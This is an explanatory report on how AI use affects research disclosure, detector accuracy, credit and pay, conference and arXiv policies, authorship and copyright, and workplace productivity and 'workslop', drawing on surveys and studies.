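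Even 7% is low compared with estimates of use. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated from changes in word frequency that 77% of open-access biomedical papers in 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing, and 89% in December. These papers are from another field, and the method can't distinguish a corrected comma from a discussion section that AI wrote. Since many journals exempt grammar checks, some of the authors who disclosed nothing broke no rule. But *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that nearly half of the journal authors in an Oxford University Press survey did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use.

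The most recent comparison of declared and detected AI use, *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026), examined economics working papers, which are circulated before publication, from 24 series up to October 2026. The share that disclosed AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in the last four months studied. Fourie also ran a program that flags AI-like prose. Only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use, and about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use were flagged.

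The flag shows only that a text resembles AI writing, so it does not establish that seven in eight of the flagged authors were hiding something. The second figure suggests that declared and detected use have little to do with each other. About four in five of the disclosures concerned tasks such as coding, data work or analysis, which leave no trace in an introduction's wording. The detector and the disclosures therefore mostly measure different things, and neither gives the true rate of compliance.

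Many more authors answer when a venue asks directly. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that encouraged a separate section for them. At EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference where authors could use a checklist, 40% of accepted papers had disclosures. But 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common contained the same word-for-word statement that AI had only polished the language and that the authors took full responsibility. The statement may be true for some of those papers, but copied wording is weak evidence that it is.

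### What detectors get wrong

AI detectors rarely mistake older human writing for AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither of the detectors tested, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found monthly false-flag rates of 0 to 2.2% in medical papers from before ChatGPT became popular.

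Detectors have more trouble with human writing edited by AI, a use many journals permit. When the researchers had AI lightly edit the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The flags correctly indicated some AI use, but an editor who took them as proof that AI had written the text would falsely accuse many people. Detection is also easy to evade. After the researchers had AI-written abstracts rewritten to sound human, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

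The NeurIPS organisers got a better result from Pangram, which flagged none of ten passages from before ChatGPT after AI had proofread or lightly copy-edited them. But with only ten passages, the true rate for either kind of editing could be as high as one in four. The organisers' main safeguard was that they rejected nobody over a single passage. The program would have to wrongly flag many passages in the same paper for its author to be wrongly rejected, although this might well happen to someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

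The chance that a flagged review broke the rule also depends on how many reviews break it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the detector Pangram misclassified as AI-generated about 3% of reviews that AI had only polished. Suppose a conference permits polishing and receives 1,000 reviews, of which AI wrote 50 and polished 950. If the detector catches all 50, it also wrongly flags about 29 polished reviews, so more than a third of the flagged reviews followed the rule. If AI wrote 300 and polished 700, and the detector catches all 300, it wrongly flags 21, or about one in 15 flagged reviews.

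A detector can also miss AI use that authors have declared. In the medical study, the detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had declared using AI, perhaps because many had used AI for too little of the text. So a journal can't use a detector to confirm a disclosure or to prove that an author who disclosed nothing has cheated.

### When the employer requires AI

Professionals remain responsible for their work even when their employer requires them to use AI. A junior lawyer whose firm grades her on AI use is still personally responsible to the court for an invented citation. The American Bar Association's model rules, on which most states base their own, bind a lawyer even when she acts on someone else's orders. They excuse her only if she followed a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question, and whether a fictitious case exists is not arguable. If a supervisor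 ordered the misconduct, both are responsible.

Programmers can face the same conflict even without a professional licence. Many people contribute to the Linux kernel as part of their jobs. A contributor whose employer tracks her AI use must still review every line the AI wrote before she signs off. Producing more AI-assisted code benefits her at work, but she risks her standing with the maintainers if she hasn't read it.

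The conflict is mostly about time. Suppose a brief takes ten hours to write without AI. With AI, the draft takes two hours, but it cites 20 cases, and checking them at 12 minutes each takes another four hours. The lawyer still saves four hours per brief. If her firm looks only at the drafting time, it may expect five briefs in ten hours, but five properly checked briefs take 30. She can then miss the target, work unpaid evenings or skip the checks, and only skipping the checks puts her licence at risk. It is unclear how often lawyers do this, because a firm's records show finished briefs but not skipped checks.

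Some employers' AI requirements conflict directly with outside bans. A lawyer can't use AI for a filing before the Ohio judge who bans it, even if her firm grades her on using AI, and a programmer can't send AI-generated code to Gentoo. A less obvious conflict arises when a firm requires an AI tool that sends data to an outside company, and a client refuses consent. An employer with a mandate therefore has to exempt work on which a court, client or project forbids AI, and count time spent checking as part of the job. Amazon makes an allowance for engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI, but that doesn't cover work where AI would help and someone else prohibits it.

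### Disclose everything, something or nothing?

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosure of AI use, and that researchers should treat disclosure as an integral part of their work. He opens the essay by disclosing that he used an AI model for tasks such as checking facts and finding words he could not recall, and that he wrote all the text himself. A rule that covers every use spares people from deciding which uses are minor, which freelancers and their clients often disagree about. If everyone has to include a statement, honest users also stand out less.

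However, full disclosure can be difficult. After many exchanges with a chatbot, as Glickman observed, even an honest author may struggle to separate her own reasoning from its suggestions. Blanket rules also produce many trivial statements. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data, which readers have much more reason to know about. The difference is partly because editing is far more common. People who disclose AI use may also lose trust, even when disclosure is compulsory, and readers barely use the information. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that a researcher who admits using AI for translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not her first language.

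Mohapatra and Pruthi prefer a rule based on what the AI did. They asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose each of 21 uses of AI, on a scale from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Generating artificial data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, translating a paper 3.31 and writing or editing code 2.96, while polishing the text scored below 2.5. They suggest making disclosure mandatory for uses that score at least 3.5, recommended for those that score from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional for the rest.

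This is the most useful of the proposals for readers, because authors would give information where AI could change the findings. The cut-offs are less convincing. Proposing hypotheses is only just above the cut-off, respondents disagreed widely, and the sample consisted of people who chose to answer a survey about disclosure. Ratings also depended on how the task was done, rising by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with little supervision and falling by almost as much when the human did most of it and checked the output closely. Authors who don't want to disclose their use of AI can always judge that they were closely involved.

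The argument against requiring disclosure is that people should review work the same way, and hold it to the same standard, whether or not its author used AI. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* takes roughly this view of code, although it also tells contributors to check the terms of their AI tools. Disclosure also gives readers almost no information if nine in ten papers involve AI. During a 2025 debate among kernel developers, reported by LWN, Kees Cook argued that a ban on AI-generated code would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". A disclosure rule is no easier to enforce against someone who rewrites the output.

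This argument works best where others can check the finished work, and badly where they can't. A judge can look up a citation and a maintainer can test code, so a duty to verify protects them better than a disclaimer does. But readers who assume that every scientist uses AI still won't know that it made up the data for a particular experiment, and a client who assumes that every lawyer uses AI hasn't agreed to let her lawyer upload her medical records.

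## Who gets the credit and the pay for AI-assisted work?

Readers can learn from a disclosure that an author used AI, but not how much credit the author still deserves. Managers have to decide this when they set bonuses, and universities when they hire. People tend to give credit to whoever made the important decisions, but it is difficult to tell who that was from a finished report or proof.

### How people divide credit

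*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about cases where someone created a text with a human or AI partner. The credit respondents gave the partner depended on the type and size of its contribution and on who took the initiative. They consistently gave an AI less credit than a human for an equivalent contribution.

Credit for AI-assisted work is not a fixed sum, so the human author doesn't necessarily keep the credit that the AI doesn't get. When Gai's reviewers thought less of an engineer for using AI, the engineer lost credit and nobody gained it.

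People also distinguish between kinds of contribution in their own work. In August 2026, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. Respondents felt they owned the work when they had led it, rewritten it or gone back and forth with the AI, but not when they had only approved its suggestions. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. They also did not feel they owned work they didn't understand. One respondent felt no responsibility for a program that AI had largely written, and expected to be annoyed at having to repair it.

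Being able to do the work alone mattered less to respondents' sense of ownership. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they felt they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two people who could not draw felt great ownership of illustrations that AI had made to their design. Many of the disowned tasks were routine emails and formatting, which respondents could easily have done themselves but didn't care about.

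People who were proud of their work were not always willing to disclose that they had used AI. Some respondents disclosed it to avoid taking more credit than they deserved. Others were proud of their work but kept quiet because of the stigma or for fear that people would think the AI had done everything. They were more comfortable explaining what they had used it for than accepting a simple label. A manager therefore can't assume that an employee who says nothing about AI contributed little. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so it is better evidence of why people feel this way than of how many do.

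Losing a sense of ownership can also affect motivation. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt less connected to creative work they had made with AI than to work they had made alone, and rated the AI-assisted work as less creative. They also reported less motivation and more guilt and shame. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes experiments with advertising slogans in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants found a task less meaningful and put in less effort when they believed AI had done the creative part. The effects were small, but they could add up for someone who works with AI output every day.

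### What people pay workers who use AI

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reported 11 studies on whether people also pay AI users less, and a later version, *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), has 13 studies with 4,956 participants. Participants decided how much to pay workers who had or had not used AI tools, and they consistently paid the AI users less.

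The effect held across different tasks, kinds of worker, and forms and timing of payment, regardless of what participants thought of the quality of the work. Some studies used imagined scenarios, but participants also paid less when setting real pay for gig workers.

AI users were paid less because participants thought they had made less effort and had less agency, which the researchers define as being the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. Suppose one designer thinks of an advertisement and has AI draw it, while another asks AI for ten ideas and chooses one. Both may work for 20 minutes, but the first has much more agency. Workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay.

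The researcher Christoph Riedl advises workers to keep control of the core task and explain exactly what they did, according to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*. Explaining helps only if managers believe the explanation. The same article describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI had done all his good work. He thinks this assumption delayed a promotion.

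The penalty was also smaller where an employment contract did not allow pay cuts. Freelancers and employees who depend on discretionary bonuses are therefore probably more exposed than people on fixed salaries. This may partly explain why Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect above 2% in Danish pay records, even though participants in experiments readily pay AI users less. Employers can still give AI users smaller raises later, and those records ended in 2024.

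A lower fee doesn't always leave a freelancer worse off. Suppose AI use reduces her fee for a job by a share *p* and the time it takes by a share *s*. Her hourly earnings are then

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*)

times what they were, so she gains whenever *p* is smaller than *s*. If a client pays 20% less for a job that now takes half as long, she earns 60% more per hour. But if she charges by the hour and the client cuts her rate by 20%, she earns only 40% of her former fee for that job, and needs other work to fill the time she saved.

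It is reasonable for the price of a job to fall if AI makes it quicker for everyone. The experiments are instead about paying one worker less than another because of how they worked. This is hard to justify if a client wanted only the finished product, but easier if an employer is also paying for skills it will need later.

The Next Web calls the research a meta-analysis, which usually means a statistical summary of studies by many teams, but one team ran all 13 studies. The closest independent evidence comes from experiments in which nobody set a wage, so they aren't replications. Niszczota and Grützner found that people gave up money to destroy AI users' bonuses, and in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers who scored each other's profiles gave lower scores for relying on AI. Together, these findings make it likely that the pay penalty is real, but they don't show how large it is when a manager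 sets an ordinary salary.

### Can AI lower wages without any prejudice?

Pay could fall even if employers thought no less of AI users. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an employer who can't write a worker's effort into a contract. In the model, AI makes all work easier, but it helps more with satisfactory work than with excellent work, so it costs employers more to persuade people to do their best.

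An invented example shows how this works. Careful work gives an excellent result 90% of the time, and merely satisfactory work does so 50% of the time. The employer can't see which kind of effort the worker made, so it pays a bonus *b* for each excellent result. If careful work costs the worker *C* in effort and satisfactory work costs *S*, she chooses careful work only when

0.9*b* − *C* ≥ 0.5*b* − *S*, or *b* ≥ (*C* − *S*) / 0.4.

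The employer can also settle for satisfactory work and pay a flat wage that just covers the effort it takes. Suppose careful work is worth 20 to the employer on average and satisfactory work 12.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost of careful work (*C*) | 8 | 7 |
| Effort cost of satisfactory work (*S*) | 4 | 1 |
| Bonus needed for careful work (*b*) | 10 | 15 |
| Average pay for careful work | 9 | 13.5 |
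| Pay for satisfactory work | 4 | 1 |
| Employer's profit from careful work | 11 | 6.5 |
| Employer's profit from satisfactory work | 8 | 11 |

With AI, the employer's better option changes from paying for careful work to accepting satisfactory work, and the worker's pay falls from 9 to 1. Careful work would still create more value overall (20 − 7 = 13, against 12 − 1 = 11), but the employer would keep only half of the 13 after paying the bonus, whereas it keeps all 11 from satisfactory work. This result depends on AI reducing the effort cost of satisfactory work more than that of careful work. If it reduced both by the same amount, the bonus would stay at 10.

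Workers interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* (2026) had different expectations about how AI would affect their pay. One IT worker expected no change because everybody would soon be using AI. Another thought that a company paying for both an AI tool and an employee would try to spend less on the employee. Three healthcare workers expected hospitals to recover the cost of AI from their salaries. These are predictions from a few people, but they show that workers worry about how managers judge them and also about the cost of the tools.

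### Whose thinking is in the work?

To pay for an employee's contribution, a manager has to know what it was. In Singapore, 63% of business leaders said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026). If an employee researches a report, then has one AI tool draft it and another refine it, her manager can't tell who framed the problem or caught a critical mistake.

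The figure comes from a Nielsen Media Research survey of 200 directors and senior managers, commissioned by the software company monday.com. Its regional vice-president, Chris Jordan, recommends making work traceable, so that managers can see the brief, the main decisions and the AI's contribution in one place. The company sells a platform for organising work, so it benefits if employers follow his advice.

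Still, the survey reflects poorly on employers that have already changed how they evaluate staff, as 87% of the leaders surveyed had. Of those leaders, 79% now placed more value on how well people prompt AI and 75% rewarded how often they use it, while only 63% gave more weight to critical thinking. Jordan himself objects to rewarding frequent use. Mimecast's managers don't reward it, but they still have to judge whose ideas they are looking at.

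Better records would help only partly. Most tracing tools identify who wrote or changed each piece of a text or program. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) argues that these tools miss how the AI influenced what the person was trying to make. Its method breaks a person's goal into smaller requirements and follows each one through the conversation. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the AI may have little influence over the general direction but more over small decisions that users don't always notice. An analyst could honestly say that the plan for a report was hers, without realising that the chatbot had chosen which three competitors to compare.

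The amount of recorded activity is a poor guide to credit too. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, notes that people don't judge creative contribution by how much the person or the AI did. One sentence that rejects a bad plan can matter more than 50 edits. Even a perfect record wouldn't settle whether AI's contribution should reduce someone's professional credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* points out that this depends on workplace norms.

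Jordan's suggestion to assess people at decision points is more promising than counting edits. A manager would ask who framed the problem, who challenged the AI's output and who made the final call. Much the same things made people feel they owned their work and led Kim's participants to pay AI users more. But these questions take more of a manager's time than reading a finished report, and an employee can use the same chatbot to prepare a flattering account of her decisions.

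### From proving theorems to explaining them

Theoretical computer scientists, who prove theorems about what computers can and can't do efficiently, have gone further than most in changing how they give credit. A new proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the problem, because proofs were so hard to find without that understanding. Because of AI, this is no longer true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper on its proof without AI.

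The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. The program committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. Such authors could not answer questions about their papers at the conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other.

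Each person may be an author of at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, which were previously hidden from reviewers. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Authors may use AI for the research and slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen.

The STOC call for papers describes the written paper as the main thing under review. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the video. A correct and important proof could therefore be rejected because of a bad recording, while another author's equally bad recording goes unwatched.

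The five-paper limit did not keep the number of submissions down. The two previous conferences each had about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. The public list from STOC has 1,665. There might have been more without the limit, but it affects only people who would have submitted six or more papers, so it does not stop newcomers from submitting one AI-written paper each. Watching every video once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 690 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

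A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also wants departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance in a "chalk talk", where they explain their research at a blackboard and take questions. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) supports the guidelines and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality before quantity. He also repeats a remark implying that deans judge researchers by how much they publish.

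Fortnow also explains why the older evidence has become less useful. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so a paper never showed who had done what. Once committees use AI disclosures to judge candidates, people will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters could provide the missing information, but many now appear to be AI-generated too. A live talk is harder to fake because the committee can ask about a step the candidate did not prepare. The STOC video lacks this advantage because viewers cannot ask questions.

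### What it costs to reward understanding

A test of understanding favours people who explain things well. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports several of the changes but raises concerns that the videos will hurt non-native English speakers and strengthen unconscious biases. The five-paper limit might also hurt students with active advisers, because an adviser can't be on a sixth submission. Since every submission must be public, some authors may hold back early results that a rival could extend.

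The hiring proposal puts younger researchers at a disadvantage. An established candidate can present 15 papers from before July 2026 plus three new ones, but someone who started a doctorate that year can present only three. The cut-off makes sense if older papers are better evidence of the author's own ability. But candidates won't all compete on equal terms for years, and until then departments will have to spend more time on interviews.

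There is also a case for continuing to reward results. A correct proof is useful to other researchers even if its author can't explain it. Conferences and universities have good reason to care whether authors understand their results, because a conference can offer only a limited number of talks and a university hires people to teach and do research for decades. A public archive has much less reason to care, as long as the result is correct.

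Since 1 October, arXiv, the archive most used by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, has limited each person to two submissions a month. It had been receiving far more papers than its volunteer moderators could comfortably handle. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, while a lone researcher has no one to share the limit with.

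Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the cap, and that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record. She argues that research done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out better practices. The cap rations moderators' attention without testing anyone's understanding, so a careful researcher has to wait to post a third good paper, even though a careless one can post two bad ones.

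Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* in Times Higher Education. But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years means growing about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed growth a little, although one month is too short to tell.

The two sets of rules also conflict. STOC requires authors to post their papers to arXiv before its deadline of 2 November. Someone with five papers could personally submit at most four between 1 October and the deadline, so a co-author had to submit the fifth.

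### Why AI can't be an author

STOC requires all listed authors to be human, and scholarly journals generally have the same rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, explains that a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work, declare a conflict of interest, or sign a copyright agreement. Authorship therefore carries responsibility as well as credit, so AI can't be listed as an author even when it contributes to the work.

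A mathematician who only supplies a question and checks the proof that AI found becomes the proof's sole author, because nobody else can take responsibility for it. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, doubts that conferences require disclosure for the sake of credit, because if they did, they would let AI be an author. A statement of who did what could still help a hiring committee, but candidates would then have the incentive to mislead that Fortnow describes.

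US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. The US Copyright Office explained in a January 2025 report that people can copyright text they wrote themselves, their creative arrangement of AI-generated material, and sufficiently creative changes to it. Prompts alone are generally not enough, because they don't give the user enough control over how the AI expresses an idea.

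Most employees would not own the copyright anyway, because US law normally treats the employer as the author and owner of what they write as part of their job. The human authorship requirement therefore matters more to the employer, since a rival may be free to copy an advertisement that AI wrote entirely. A company that wants to protect AI-assisted work needs evidence of what its staff contributed. Managers need the same information to appraise employees, and they find it hard to get.

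## What does widespread AI use do to workload and relations between colleagues?

AI can make one person on a team more productive while adding to another's workload. An employee who writes a report with AI may save several hours, but somebody still has to check it. If she leaves that to her colleagues, it takes up some of their time.

### Reported and measured productivity

In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, including 17% who called the effect extremely positive. Only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. Gallup concludes that most people use AI within their existing ways of working. The gap between 65% and 14% exaggerates the contrast, because the first figure includes mildly positive answers and the second only the strongest. The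 shares who gave the strongest answer to each question were close, at 17% and 14%.

Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 21% of leaders called AI's effect extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. The people who set AI requirements may therefore have a better experience of AI than those who must meet them. Among employees who used AI for one or two purposes, 45% saw a positive effect, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. However, people probably also find more uses for a tool that already helps them.

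Employees can misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took 19% longer, although the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and prompting may feel quicker than writing code because it takes less effort.

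METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, which according to Dubach covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and newly recruited ones 4% less, but the data for both groups were compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the follow-up understated its benefit.

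Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The tools have improved since then, so the two experiments are better evidence that people misjudge time savings than of how much time AI saves now.

Measures of output can also miss real benefits. Agarwal and colleagues found that technical staff at JetBrains reported saving time in 91% of their evaluations of coding agents, with a median saving of 10 hours in the past week. If these reports are accurate, a 40-hour week's work would have taken 50 hours without AI. Yet when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits.

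Both findings could be accurate, because much of the reported saving came from work other than coding. People who used agents only for coding reported a median saving of 3 hours, while those who also used them for at least two other activities, such as research or planning, reported a median of 10. When asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". An engineer who builds a prototype in two hours instead of twelve may report saving ten hours, even if she would never have built it without AI and so has gained no free time.

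Some of the benefit may go to colleagues. JetBrains staff described fixing bugs in systems they didn't know and doing tasks they would otherwise have postponed or handed to someone else. They tended to report saving more time when they thought the work would otherwise have needed more colleagues. But they reported only their own hours, not the time colleagues spent on AI-generated material.

### From the sender to the recipient

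Suppose a manager asks an analyst for a report on three competitors. Without AI, she would spend five hours writing it and one hour checking it. Instead, she gives her notes to a chatbot, but doesn't tell it that the client has already rejected one competitor's product, or that the manager wants a recommendation rather than an overview. Half an hour later she has ten polished pages, which she skims and sends.

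The manager can't tell from the report's polish how carefully she has read it. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that workplaces treat a finished document as evidence of work, but the same document can now take very different amounts of effort and attention. He notices a market share that looks wrong and asks where it came from. She doesn't know, so he can no longer trust the other figures. He has to trace each one without having done the research, add what the chatbot didn't know about the client, and decide what to recommend. He could send the report back, but he has already spent time finding out that it needs more work.

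The table compares the hours in this example with some alternatives. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Who checks the report | Analyst's hours | Recipients' hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, without AI | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Analyst, with AI | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Manager, with AI | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Three recipients separately, with AI | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |

If the manager checks the report, the company still saves three hours, but he spends six times as long on it as he did before. He and the analyst would probably give Gallup opposite answers about whether AI makes them more productive. If three people receive the report and each checks it, the company loses time overall. So it is usually best for the sender to check it, since she only has to do it once and knows the material better.

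Collaboration software has long had this problem, because it can help one person by giving more work to another who doesn't benefit. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) mention it in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, a study of what Microsoft employees value in human colleagues and in AI. They interviewed 22 employees and surveyed 1,534 more. Respondents wanted AI to show its sources and its uncertainty, but they wanted people to take responsibility for the result. As one put it, "People need to stand behind what they produce", which the analyst in the example can't do for a figure she never checked.

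Much of the manager's extra work arises because the chatbot lacked context. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often used AI, including doctors, an accountant and an animator. AI developers try to supply context by giving models more documents, past conversations and data about the user. But a professional's context also includes who will read the work and what those readers already know or need, which may not be in any document. Adding documents can also make the output worse, because models tend not to use helpful information in the middle of a long input.

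The professionals made up for this themselves. A doctor told the AI to write for patients at the level of an 11- or 14-year-old, but to use formal technical language for other doctors. A research analyst asked for eight sentences and cut them down to two or three for a newsletter. Others kept a separate conversation for each client or project, or used AI only for a first draft. This work takes up some of the time that AI saves, and if the sender skips it, the recipient has to do extra work.

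AI can also save the recipient time. The same doctor used it to turn 20 or 30 pages of hospital records into a timeline of a patient's stay, and a project manager used it to turn sticky notes and flip charts from an event into a readable draft. The interviews show how these problems and benefits arise but not how common they are, because the researchers chose a small group of frequent users.

### Workslop

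Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to correct or complete. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the term in September 2025 with a survey of 1,150 American desk workers. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), they described it to respondents without using the word. Of those surveyed, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

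Fortune (2025) describes the $186 as a monthly cost per employee, but BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* applies it only to affected employees. For a company of 10,000, the annual cost is about $8.9 million if 40% of employees are affected, which is close to the published figure, and over $22 million if all of them are.

Even the lower total overstates what AI costs the company. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told AB, a magazine for accountants, that the nearly two hours recipients spend are only about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the cost to roughly $32 a month for each affected employee, or $1.5 million a year for the company. This still leaves out the time the sender saves. If she saves an hour and her colleague loses 20 minutes, the company gains 40 minutes, but the colleague still has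 good reason to be annoyed.

BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if they believe workslop is an expensive problem with how people work. Its respondents also had to judge whether AI had produced the work, and some may have blamed AI for a colleague's own poor writing.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2026 with 962 full-time desk workers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*, reports that 38% had received workslop and lost an average of 3.4 hours a month to it. She calls this an increase from two hours the year before, but the earlier figure was for each instance. If recipients earned $50 an hour, the 2025 figure of $186 a month would already amount to 3.7 hours. The two surveys therefore don't show that the problem has grown.

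In the 2026 survey, 52.7% of respondents said they had sent workslop, more than said they had noticed receiving it. Sending it was more common where employers encouraged AI use. People at those workplaces probably use AI more often, which could explain the difference even if encouragement doesn't make them more careless.

In the JetBrains survey, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. That is about seven hours a month, twice BetterUp's figure, but it covers all suspected AI material rather than just bad work. Team leads were more likely than others to handle such material (73% compared with 50%) but reported no greater benefit from AI. Still, 1.6 hours is much less than the 10 hours that agent users typically reported saving. If both estimates are roughly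 right, the teams gained time overall while their leads took on more of the checking.

Workslop also harms relations between colleagues. In the 2025 survey, more than half of recipients were annoyed by it, and about half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability. In 2026, 36% wanted to avoid working with the sender again. Unlike the managers who distrusted AI users whose work they had never seen, these recipients were judging work they found poor, so their lower opinion of the sender may be reasonable even if they have nothing against AI.

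### Banning AI-written messages

Some employers have responded by banning AI from internal messages. Tangermann, citing a November 2026 Business Insider report, describes a tech recruiting company that bans it from all internal communication. Another chief executive threatened to fire employees only for using unedited ChatGPT text.

The narrower rule fits the problem better, because it still allows an employee to use AI to correct her grammar or shorten a draft, as long as she reads the result. But neither rule is easy to enforce, since managers can't reliably recognise AI-written text.

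A ban on AI-written messages inconveniences employees less than a ban on AI-written reports would, because writing two points in a chat takes only a minute. If a chatbot expands them into five paragraphs, every recipient has to find the two points again. Lütke similarly complained that Shopify's staff use AI to turn an email into "a big missive" when it should help them condense one. Two companies are too few to establish how common such bans are, and neither ban, as Tangermann describes it, stops employees from using AI for other work.

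### More output and longer days

AI can also increase workload by making it easy to produce more material that people have to check. Osmonbekov quotes Duolingo's von Ahn, who said in May 2026 that if the company needs 1,000 stories for language learners, 20% of what AI writes may be "pure slop". Someone would have to read all 1,000 stories to find the 200 bad ones.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI affected workloads at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The research ran from April to December 2025 (Willison, 2026). Ye regularly observed people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI subscriptions to all its staff but didn't require anyone to use them, according to ITPro.

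Ye told Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, such as running AI agents during meetings. They enjoyed the momentum at the time, but looking back, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Willison, a programmer, writes that he also finds the productivity boost exhausting.

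Such employees may be glad to do more at first, but Ye explains that managers and colleagues get used to the higher output, and the extra effort becomes the standard. The employer then gains most of the time that AI saves. In the Danish survey, too, most chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Ranganathan and Ye recommend pausing before major decisions, handling non-urgent AI output in batches, and protecting time for people to talk to each other.

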